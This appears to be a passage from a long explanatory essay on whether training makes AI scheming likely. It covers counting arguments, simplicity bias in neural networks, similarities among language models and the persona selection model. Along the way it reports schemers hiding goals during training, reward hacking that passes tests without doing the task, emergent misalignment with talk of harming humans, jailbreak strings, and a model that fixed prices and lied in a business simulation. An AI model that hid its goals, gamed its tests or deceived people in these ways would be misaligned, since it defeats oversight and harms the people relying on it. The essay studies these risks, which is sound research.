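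Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more random levels helped further. This is striking because so little reward was at stake. If an agent that only runs right picks up about half of the randomly placed coins by accident, it misses coins in only about 1 per cent of its training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

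Changing the training doesn't always work so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go there. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour more than the shape.

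Both sides can use these results. Even with some random levels, a vast number of strange rules would fit everything the agent saw in training, such as "get the coin, except in levels that never appeared in training". The agent learned none of these. It learned to go right if that was enough in training, and otherwise learned to get the coin. This is strong evidence against treating all the goals that fit as equally likely. But the goal the agent learned at first was not the one the researchers wanted, and they found out only by testing it in a situation where the two goals led to different behaviour.

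None of these agents could have been a schemer, because a network that plays CoinRun doesn't know that anyone is training it. A schemer would have collected the randomly placed coins too, to hide its real goal. The cure therefore works on an AI that has learned the wrong goal but isn't hiding it. It might also prevent scheming if developers used it before the AI understood its situation, but it would be much less reliable afterwards.

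### Clever animals with legs

In May 2026 a LessWrong post that compared counting arguments in AI safety to maps revived the dispute. On a common world map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, which is really about 14 times larger. Similarly, the share of AIs that seem dangerous depends on whether one describes them by their goals, their behaviour or the numbers in their networks. The post recommended studying the process that produces AIs and being sceptical of anyone who claimed to know what future AIs would want, whether the claim was hopeful or gloomy.

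One reader objected that this only moves the problem to the choice of how to describe AIs. He argued that friendly goals are rare under almost every description, and that making them common would require building a lot of very specific information into the description. He imagined a gigantic language model and every possible setting of its parameters. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, he argued, but only a vanishingly small share of those superintelligences would be friendly.

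The post's writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave an example from biology. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. The objector's reasoning implies that clever animals with legs should be almost impossible, but evolution has produced many of them because legs help animals find food and escape danger. The writer added that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

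The example shows that a property can be very rare among the possibilities and very common among the results, but not that friendliness is such a property. Legs become common only where they help. Dolphins are clever, but their ancestors lost their hind legs after moving into the sea. An animal also can't get the benefits of legs by pretending to have them, whereas an AI may be able to earn its reward by pretending to be friendly.

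The objector gave a random superintelligent network odds of one in 10^9999 of being friendly, a network trained on existing data about a 20 per cent chance, and one given further training perhaps 50 per cent. He said these were just the first numbers that came into his head. But if training can improve the odds that much, the outcome depends almost entirely on training, and the count contributes little. The two of them ended up fairly close together, agreeing that counting gives some evidence. The writer added that this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how people really train AIs.

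Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, is harsher and compares such arguments to those of creationists, who calculate the odds of a protein forming by chance and conclude that evolution is impossible. Natural selection modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The proteins that detect red and green light in our eyes are about 96 per cent similar, so one could easily arise from the other. Developers likewise start with human data and earlier AIs and change them step by step.

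The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats training as a random draw. But natural selection isn't a random draw either, and it has produced many animals that deceive others. A cuckoo, for example, lays eggs that resemble those of another bird, which then raises the chick at the expense of its own young. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still produce a disaster, and denies only that the size of the space of possible minds makes one inevitable.

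### What is left of the argument

The strict version of the counting argument fails because it assumes that every AI that would score well in training is equally likely. The experiments with addition and coins show that training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others that fit equally well. Hubinger's version counts programs instead of functions, which avoids the false prediction about overfitting, but it depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

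Carlsmith's looser version of the argument still holds in a modest form. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that training treats schemers and other AIs alike. If it does, a schemer is almost certain, because schemers far outnumber the other possible AIs. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that training works against schemers so strongly that only one AI in a hundred would be one. Her overall probability of a schemer is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1, or about 11 per cent.

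Her answer depends mainly on the 10 per cent, which is a judgement about training, and hardly changes whether schemers outnumber other AIs by a thousand to one or by 2^100 to one. To get down to 0.1 per cent, she would have to be at least 99.9 per cent sure that training doesn't treat schemers and other AIs alike. Belrose and Pope give reasons to think that training works against schemers, but these are far too tentative to justify that much confidence. Their figure also covers future AI systems in general, while Carlsmith's applies only to AIs with coherent goals. If only one advanced AI in ten had such goals and the rest couldn't scheme, his 25 per cent would become 2.5 per cent overall.

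The looser argument is therefore a reason not to dismiss scheming, and a good one to look for it, but it can't justify a probability such as 25 per cent. Carlsmith describes it as a move towards agnosticism about what training favours. Direct evidence about which networks training tends to produce could quickly outweigh it in either direction.

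## Neural networks with randomly chosen weights

Belrose and Pope counted functions, and Hubinger replied that they should have counted the networks or programs that compute those functions. For small networks, researchers can measure how much this choice matters by drawing many networks at random and recording which functions they compute.

### Drawing weights and drawing functions

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the results and one further number, and passes on a value that depends on the total. Training adjusts the multipliers and the added number, which are called parameters or weights. Networks with different weights can compute the same function, meaning they give the same answer to every possible input.

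The smallest example is a single neuron with one yes-or-no input, written as 1 or 0. It multiplies the input by a weight *w*, adds a number *b*, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. It can compute four functions: always answer yes, always answer no, copy the input, and reverse the input. If we choose one of these functions at random, with equal probability, each has a 25 per cent chance.

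Suppose we draw *w* and *b* instead, independently and from the same bell curve centred on zero. The total is *b* when the input is 0 and *b* + *w* when it is 1, so the answer changes with the input only if *w* has the opposite sign to *b* and is larger in size. Each of these conditions has a probability of 1/2, and both hold only one time in four. "Always yes" and "always no" now have a 37.5 per cent chance each, while copying and reversing have 12.5 per cent each.

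As with Bertrand's chords, each method treats a set of options evenly, but the two give different results. The neuron gives constant answers more often because more combinations of weights lead to them, not because anyone designed it to. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) finds a similar bias in larger networks, where random weights favour functions that answer nearly always yes or nearly always no. It also proves that, in infinitely wide networks, this bias grows with the number of layers.

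### Seven yes-or-no inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two middle layers of 40 neurons, one yes-or-no output and about 2,000 weights. The inputs can form 2^7, or 128, patterns. A function assigns a yes-or-no answer to each pattern, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network can compute almost all of them. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 in 10^39.

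The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared repeatedly. If all the functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would have been less than one in a billion billion. The frequencies differed by as many powers of ten as a sample of that size can reveal, and the results were similar whether the weights came from a bell curve or a flat distribution.

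Valle Pérez and colleagues plot the frequencies as a curve that closely follows a simple formula. The *r*-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(88.7 × *r*). The table below comes from this formula, not from direct counts.

| Place on the list | Probability with random weights | Compared with an equal draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1% | about 4 × 10^36 times as likely |
| 10th | 0.11% | about 4 × 10^35 times as likely |
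| 1,000,000th | one in 89 million | about 4 × 10^30 times as likely |
| last | about 3 in 10^41 | about 1/89 as likely |

In ten billion draws, the millionth function should appear about 113 times, so the experiment can check the first three rows. The last row extends the formula far beyond what sampling could check. If the formula holds that far, half of all draws come from a group that contains only one in every 18 billion billion functions.

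The common functions are simple, meaning they have short descriptions. One can write each function as a row of 128 zeros and ones. "All zeros" describes one such row completely, and "01, repeated 64 times" describes another, but a row produced by tossing a coin usually has no description much shorter than the row itself. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how far a standard compression method could shorten each row, and found that every high-probability function was highly compressible.

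They had a mathematical reason to expect this. For a broad class of procedures that turn many inputs into fewer outputs, the highest probability an output can have falls exponentially as the output becomes more complex. So if a procedure favours some outputs over others, the favoured ones will be simple. The result doesn't prove that any particular procedure does favour some outputs, so the researchers still needed to draw random networks and count their outputs.

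### Does training find what guessing would find?

Nobody builds a useful network by drawing random weights until one works. So these results are relevant to real networks only if, among the functions that fit the data, training produces each one in roughly the same proportion as random draws would.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual form of gradient descent and uses a small random batch of examples at each step. In each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same examples, starting from different random weights, and stopped each one when it got every training example right. They then gave all the networks the same new inputs, treated each pattern of answers as one function, and counted how often training produced each function.

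They also needed to know how likely random weights that fit the training examples were to compute each function. Drawing random weights until enough of them fit would take far too long, so they estimated this probability with Gaussian processes, an approximation based on infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several types of network and several tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and judging whether film reviews were favourable. Among functions that fitted the training examples perfectly, the probabilities under random weights varied by hundreds of powers of ten. Training mostly produced the tiny fraction of these functions with the highest probabilities, which also tended to give the right answers to new inputs.

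The agreement was not exact. Changing the version of gradient descent or the batch size slightly changed the distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues had also found earlier that the weights of trained networks varied much less than their calculations assumed. When they used the smaller variation instead, the upper limit on the networks' error rose above 50 per cent, which is useless for a task where guessing is right half the time. They thought this might mean that gradient descent finds better solutions than a random draw would.

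*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats with new weights until every answer is right. Slides for the paper show the method on a task with two classes of handwritten digit and only 16 training examples.

The task had to be so small because each added example makes a random network less likely to get them all right. If a random network had an even chance on each example, independently of the others, about one network in 65,536 would get all 16 right. With 100 examples, it would be about one in 10^30.

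With so few examples, the networks that Chiang and colleagues found by guessing did about as well on new cases as those they trained by gradient descent. For tasks with 100 to 1,000 examples, they used other gradient-free searches, which also gave comparable results. Because these searches improve a network step by step, they are stronger evidence that gradients aren't essential for learning a general rule than that a purely random draw would be enough.

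The experiments show that the functions considered in the counting argument about overfitting are not equally likely even before training begins, which explains much of why the argument failed.

### Turning down the preference for simplicity

A network could favour simple functions and learn well without that preference being the reason it learns well. To test the connection, Mingard, Rees and colleagues needed to change the strength of the preference and see whether learning suffered (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025). Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations.

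Another experiment also used seven yes-or-no inputs, this time with ten layers and a type of neuron for which the spread of the random starting weights affects how strongly the network favours simple functions. The preference is strong when the spread is 1 and weaker when it is 8.

The researchers picked a rule, trained the networks on the right answers for 64 of the 128 patterns, and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion (2^64) functions fit the training answers. A learner that picks one of these with equal probability does no better on the remaining patterns than coin tosses would. When the rule was simple, the network with a spread of 1 did far better than chance, while the network with a spread of 8 made many more mistakes. Both did badly on very complex rules.

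No way of learning beats any other on average across all possible rules, because for each rule there are others that give the opposite answers on the patterns the learner hasn't seen. The preference for simplicity helps only because the rules people want networks to learn tend to be fairly simple.

The network with a spread of 8 still strongly favoured simple functions. The researchers estimate that it gave each of the simplest ones about 10^25 times the average probability of a function. But the average is so low that each still had only about one chance in 30 trillion. Similarly, the builder does a million times better than chance and still usually fails.

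Whether such a preference is strong enough depends on how fast the number of functions grows with complexity. The number roughly doubles with each extra bit, meaning each extra binary digit in a function's shortest description. The table compares two strengths of preference. For each, it gives the combined chance of all the functions at a given complexity, scaled so that the figure in the third column is 1.

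| Bits of complexity | Number of functions | Combined chance if each function's chance halves with every bit | Combined chance if it halves with every two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 60 | about a billion billion | 1 | about 1 billion |

The network with a spread of 1 behaved roughly as in the third column, so a randomly drawn function was about as likely to be simple as complex. In the last column, each complex function is much less likely than each simple one, but there are so many complex functions that a random draw almost always produces one. The network with a spread of 8 had this problem, and training didn't overcome it.

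Mingard and colleagues also excluded every function above a set limit on complexity. For the learner that picked with equal probability, the error on new patterns rose steadily as they raised the limit. For the network with a spread of 1, raising the limit beyond the complexity of the rule made little difference. The higher limit let in just as many functions in both cases, but the network was very unlikely to arrive at any of the added ones. Enlarging the space of possible minds would likewise change a forecast of the next AI very little if the selection process gave the added minds hardly any probability.

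The researchers found a similar pattern with small photographs and handwritten digits. A larger spread made random networks more complex and made trained networks worse at recognising new images. They couldn't calculate all the probabilities for tasks of this size, so the claim that the same explanation applies rests on the similarity of the results.

### The odds of drawing a language model

Finding a working language model by drawing weights at random is impractical, but the odds can be estimated. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the probability that random starting weights, before any training, would give almost exactly the same predictions as the trained model.

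Their answer was about one in 10^360,000,000. They compared this to the chance of picking one particular atom from the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

To get this figure, Scherlis and Belrose treated each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Starting from the trained model, they moved in a random direction until the predictions changed by more than a small set amount, and recorded the distance. They repeated this in other directions to estimate the size of the region in which networks behave alike. The simplest version of the method gives answers that are too small by millions of powers of ten, because random directions nearly always miss the few in which the region extends furthest. They reduced the error by more often trying directions in which the region was likely to extend far, but their figure may still be too low. It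 also leaves out any network that behaves the same way with very different weights.

Even a large error would leave the odds extremely small, but Pythia 31M exists because its makers trained it. The regions' relative probabilities may be what matters for training. Suppose two kinds of network both fit the training data, and random weights would give the first with probability 10^-1000 and the second with probability 10^-1003. Random drawing would almost certainly never produce either, but a process that chose between them in proportion to these probabilities would produce the first kind 99.9 per cent of the time.

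The volume hypothesis holds that training works roughly like drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the training data. Scherlis and Belrose found some support for it, since networks that overfitted occupied smaller regions of weight space than networks that did well on new cases. They think the strongest version, in which the two processes are exactly equivalent, is "likely false for real-world neural networks". They favour weaker versions, in which the size of a whole region largely determines how often training ends there, although the chances within the region may differ from those of a random draw.

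*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, describes the hypothesis that networks can generalise without gradient descent as an open question for wide and deep networks. It studies the hypothesis in matrix factorization, a simpler problem that is a common stand-in for a network. In October 2026, *Deep lifts* argued for the hypothesis, claiming in its subtitle that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

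### Simple rules and intended rules

A preference for simple functions helps when the rule people want is the simplest one that fits the training data, but it works against them when a simpler rule also fits. In training, the CoinRun agent could always reach the coin by running to the right, so it didn't have to learn to recognise coins.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this is a general danger with difficult problems. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution that seems to work probably depends on a superficial feature of the training examples. It may pass tests on new examples from the same source, then fail once people use the system elsewhere. The paper suggests looking for such features with a network too small to learn the real task. If that network still does well, the data probably contain a shortcut.

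A rule with a short description isn't necessarily good for people. "Do whatever earns approval" is shorter than any full account of human welfare, though a rule's length in English is a poor guide to how many settings of a network's weights would produce the behaviour. The experiments on simplicity used networks that sorted patterns, pictures and reviews. None of these networks had anything that researchers could sensibly call a goal, so the results don't show whether friendly goals are simpler than unfriendly ones.

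Training large language models also differs from these experiments in ways that could matter. Mingard and colleagues (2025) suggest that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the initial preference for simplicity. If so, random weights would reveal only part of what training favours. Pythia 31M is a language model, but it is tiny by commercial standards. Scherlis and Belrose also measured how closely other networks would match its text predictions, not its goals.

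Their method might still help with Turner's objection that nobody can estimate what share of a large network's possible weights leads to scheming. In principle, researchers could train one network that schemes and one that doesn't, make sure both score equally well in training, and compare the sizes of the regions around them. They would need to know which network was the schemer, and two examples might not be typical of their kinds. Even then, the comparison would predict what training produces only to the extent that the volume hypothesis holds for networks of that size.

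## Language models trained on human writing

Commercial chatbots are thousands of times larger than Pythia 31M, but we can study where they lie among possible minds without estimating the odds of drawing one at random. Developers train them in a known sequence of stages, and each stage favours some kinds of system over others. We can compare the resulting models with one another and with people.

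### Four stages of selection

Developers begin by training a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations. *Persona selection model*, a short explanation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Predicting well takes more than copying, since a model has to keep track of what characters want and know to finish a story about them plausibly. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before its later training. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has wanted the same job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference.

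A model trained to predict human text is far more likely than a mind drawn at random to have human knowledge, phrasing and a working understanding of human motives. This training doesn't favour any one kind of character, because the text portrays nurses, swindlers and robots from films.

The developers next give the model conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust its weights so that it more often produces the replies people prefer. This favours helpful and polite answers, and anything else the people judging them like. Many people like flattery, and one case of misbehaviour that Barnett and colleagues discuss is an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Training on preferences may also reduce variety. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and that the gap was larger for models trained on human feedback.

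Developers also reward the model for completing tasks. A program often assigns the reward, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. This favours skill and persistence, but also tricks that pass the tests without completing the task. A solution earns the same reward whether or not a human would have thought of it.

Finally, companies keep the models that customers pay for and drop the others. Their choice also affects later models, because people write articles about popular assistants and post their conversations with them online. Later models learn from this text what an AI assistant is like.

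### The same wrong answers

If these stages select strongly, models from different companies should resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines wrong answers, because two accurate models would agree on the right ones even if they had nothing else in common. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. In a larger set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

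Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70 per cent of the people who err, and the other two attract 15 per cent each. When two people err independently, they will choose the same wrong answer 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² of the time, or 53.5 per cent. Some of the agreement between models therefore probably comes from the questions.

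Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. The models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match. So when the models disagreed with people, they tended to differ in the same direction.

### Time is a river

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that have no right answer, 50 times each. They used another program to score how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning essentially the same text. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a description of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, both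 wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.71 look very high. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers to the same request that gave different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and the typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

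When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The models may have converged on one idea, or people may make the comparison just as often. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus made it 2,500 years ago. The researchers tried collecting human answers to a few requests, but didn't use them because they suspected that most had come from language models.

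They also found that rewording the requests made the answers more varied. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers they could classify. The most effective rewordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, reduced this to about 35 per cent. So the models can produce a wider range of ideas than they usually do.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. Any one of the models' answers might have come from a person, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were. Similarity between models is therefore not the same as similarity to humans, and here it is one way models differ from people.

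*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that language models are alike because they share a basic design, learn to predict text and go through similar later training. The models that companies have built are much more alike than a human and a petunia, though Yudkowsky's warning that two AIs might be less alike than that may be true of possible designs. Because existing models are so similar, good behaviour in ten of them is weaker evidence than it would be in ten independent trials.

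### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

Networks may also resemble one another internally. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations approach a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who thought the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

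To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues took each item in a collection, found the ten other items that each network represented most similarly to it, and measured how much the two groups of ten overlapped. Among 78 image-recognition networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers then used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare image networks with language models trained only on text. The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of the image networks. They reason that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

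Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with much larger collections. An image network and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures and captions, but 0.8 per cent in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the image network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two image networks didn't fall in this way. Koepke and colleagues conclude that networks for text and images share broad categories but organise the details differently.

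Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found another problem, which is that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. For example, researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Larger networks have more layers, and so more pairs, which makes a high match by chance more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures of overall structure no longer showed networks converging as they grew, but there was still significant agreement between networks about which items were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend in overall structure, so it is still unclear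 whether overall structure converges as networks grow.

Even supporters disagree about what the networks might be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on its end point. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similarities between networks. It proposes, more modestly, that networks learn a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

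Huh and colleagues also cite studies that found similarities between artificial networks and brains. These studies may show that both organise what they perceive in similar ways, but they don't show that both want similar things.

### Characters from the training text

Bostrom thought that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe a looser kind of inheritance from text. In their account, a model learns to simulate a vast range of characters, called personas, while learning to predict human writing. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character people talk to. Evidence about models' motives comes mainly from what happens when researchers change their training.

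The account could explain a strange result that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then began to write, in conversations unrelated to code, that they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave such answers about a fifth of the time.

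Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would write such code. Suppose a model starts with a 90 per cent probability that the Assistant is an honest, competent programmer, 9 per cent that it is careless and 1 per cent that it is malicious. Suppose also that, without being asked, the honest programmer leaves a hole in one program in 100, the careless one in 20 and the malicious one in 50 of every 100. Each insecure program then changes the odds:

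| Insecure programs seen | Honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 58% | 40% |
| 5 | almost 0 | 8% | 92% |

The malicious character would also say cruel things about other subjects, so the change spreads beyond code. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three programmers would write it, so the examples don't favour any of them. Researchers tested this prediction by training a model on the same insecure code with prompts changed to ask for it, and the model didn't become broadly misaligned.

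The table shows the direction of the change better than its size. If training worked exactly like this, the thousands of examples Betley and colleagues used would have left almost nothing but the malicious character. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to say that later training only changes the odds of different characters.

Other experiments support a connection with the training text. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment and found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The most direct evidence comes from Tice and colleagues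 (2026), who changed the text used in the first stage of training. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

The characters in human writing include fictional machines. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips. But a paperclip-making AI is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so people who warned about such a machine helped supply the character.

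### Familiar answers from unfamiliar workings

A model can produce a human-like answer in an unfamiliar way. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as taught in school. The explanation resembled what people write about addition but didn't match what the network had done. People also describe their own thinking inaccurately, so the mismatch alone doesn't make the model alien, but few people add numbers the way the network did.

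Some of the models' mistakes are also unlike ours. Models with advanced mathematical skills have ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no and then yes in the same reply. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to those of a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C and gives the error to a character who ought to know better. On this view, the character is human-like, but the model portrays it imperfectly. This is plausible, but the theory could explain nearly any odd behaviour this way. Marks and colleagues do say that strange output would count against the theory if it served some purpose other than portraying the character, like a coded message in the novel.

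Researchers have also used automated searches to find near-nonsense strings that make a model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares think this behaviour suggests how an AI might act if it became smarter and moved into a new environment. They use this as part of their case that trained AIs will be alien. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to encounter inputs chosen to make it fail. But people already search for such inputs to current systems, and they would have even more reason to attack a more powerful one.

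The second possibility, that something alien produces the human-like answers, is sometimes pictured as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the model is the monster. It has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a picture of the model as an operating system that runs the Assistant like a program and has no goals of its own.

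Some evidence counts against an extreme version of each picture. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without marking it as part of a conversation, the model continued the text as though it came from a computer file. This looks like ordinary prediction, with no sign of a separate purpose. In another test, they wrote a message in which the user tossed a coin to choose between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the result. It gave an 88 per cent chance to the outcome that led to the probability problem and 1 per cent to the other. Across 50 versions of this test, the model typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent before its later training. Later training therefore changed the model's predictions even for words that weren't the Assistant's.

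For ordinary conversations, the evidence favours the view that training on human text has made human-like behaviour much more likely. People can predict a good deal about an assistant by asking what a helpful person would do, and changes to the training text have had the effects one would expect if this view were right. But the findings on arithmetic and nonsense strings show that the same behaviour can have different causes in a person and a model. This matters most when something goes wrong. A clerk and a calculator give the same totals, but a clerk makes mistakes when he is tired and a calculator when its battery runs down, so knowing about clerks won't help anyone predict when the calculator will fail.

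Human-like behaviour can also be bad. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise a business's profits in a simulation, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, like plenty of characters in human writing.

### When reward replaces imitation

A network can learn to pursue a goal without any human examples. In 2017 researchers reported networks that started from random weights, learned only by reward, and became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. They had no human text from which to learn characters. A forecast based on human text is therefore less reliable the more an AI's behaviour comes from reward.

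How much language models learn from their later training is unclear. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to learn encryption schemes unlike those common in the text they were first trained on, which suggests that later training mostly brings out abilities models already have. But Donoway and colleagues found the same year that small models seemed to acquire new abilities when they trained on difficult chess puzzles. In one study of models' internal features, fewer than 1 per cent of those examined were new after later training. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from human text may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make models look more human inside than they are.

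Training by reward can make a rare behaviour common, but only if the model produces it during training. Suppose a trick appears in one attempt in a million and earns 10 per cent more reward than the usual approach, and that each round multiplies its odds by 1.1. After about 145 rounds, the model would use the trick half the time. But if the model makes only 10,000 attempts, the trick has a 1 per cent chance of appearing at all. In ten million attempts, it will almost certainly appear. Human text therefore strongly influences which behaviours a short period of reward training can find, and has less influence when the training is long.

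Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse human-like characters where it can, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Their account would probably be less useful for an AI trained to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings, because human writing contains few examples of anyone doing this. They say they have not noticed the account becoming less useful for predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased later training. They work closely with Claude, but this is their impression rather than a measurement, and they also find it plausible that the account will become much less useful.

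They also describe how reward could produce a harmful result without changing any character's motives. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers reward it for answering questions well and for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Neither character lies, since Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system as a whole withholds information it has. Someone who understood both characters perfectly would still have to find out what makes the model switch between them.

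## Forecasts about AI systems checked against what happened

If the general features of AI systems are easier to foresee than the details, past forecasts should show it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that a language model's overall error in predicting text was highly predictable, but its particular abilities often came as a surprise.

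A language model's overall error in predicting text follows a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by roughly the same percentage, as long as developers also enlarge the model and its training data in the right proportions. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations, so a company could estimate a model's error before paying to train it.

OpenAI's GPT-3 improved abruptly at adding three-digit numbers as the model got larger. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a specific ability like this to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season.

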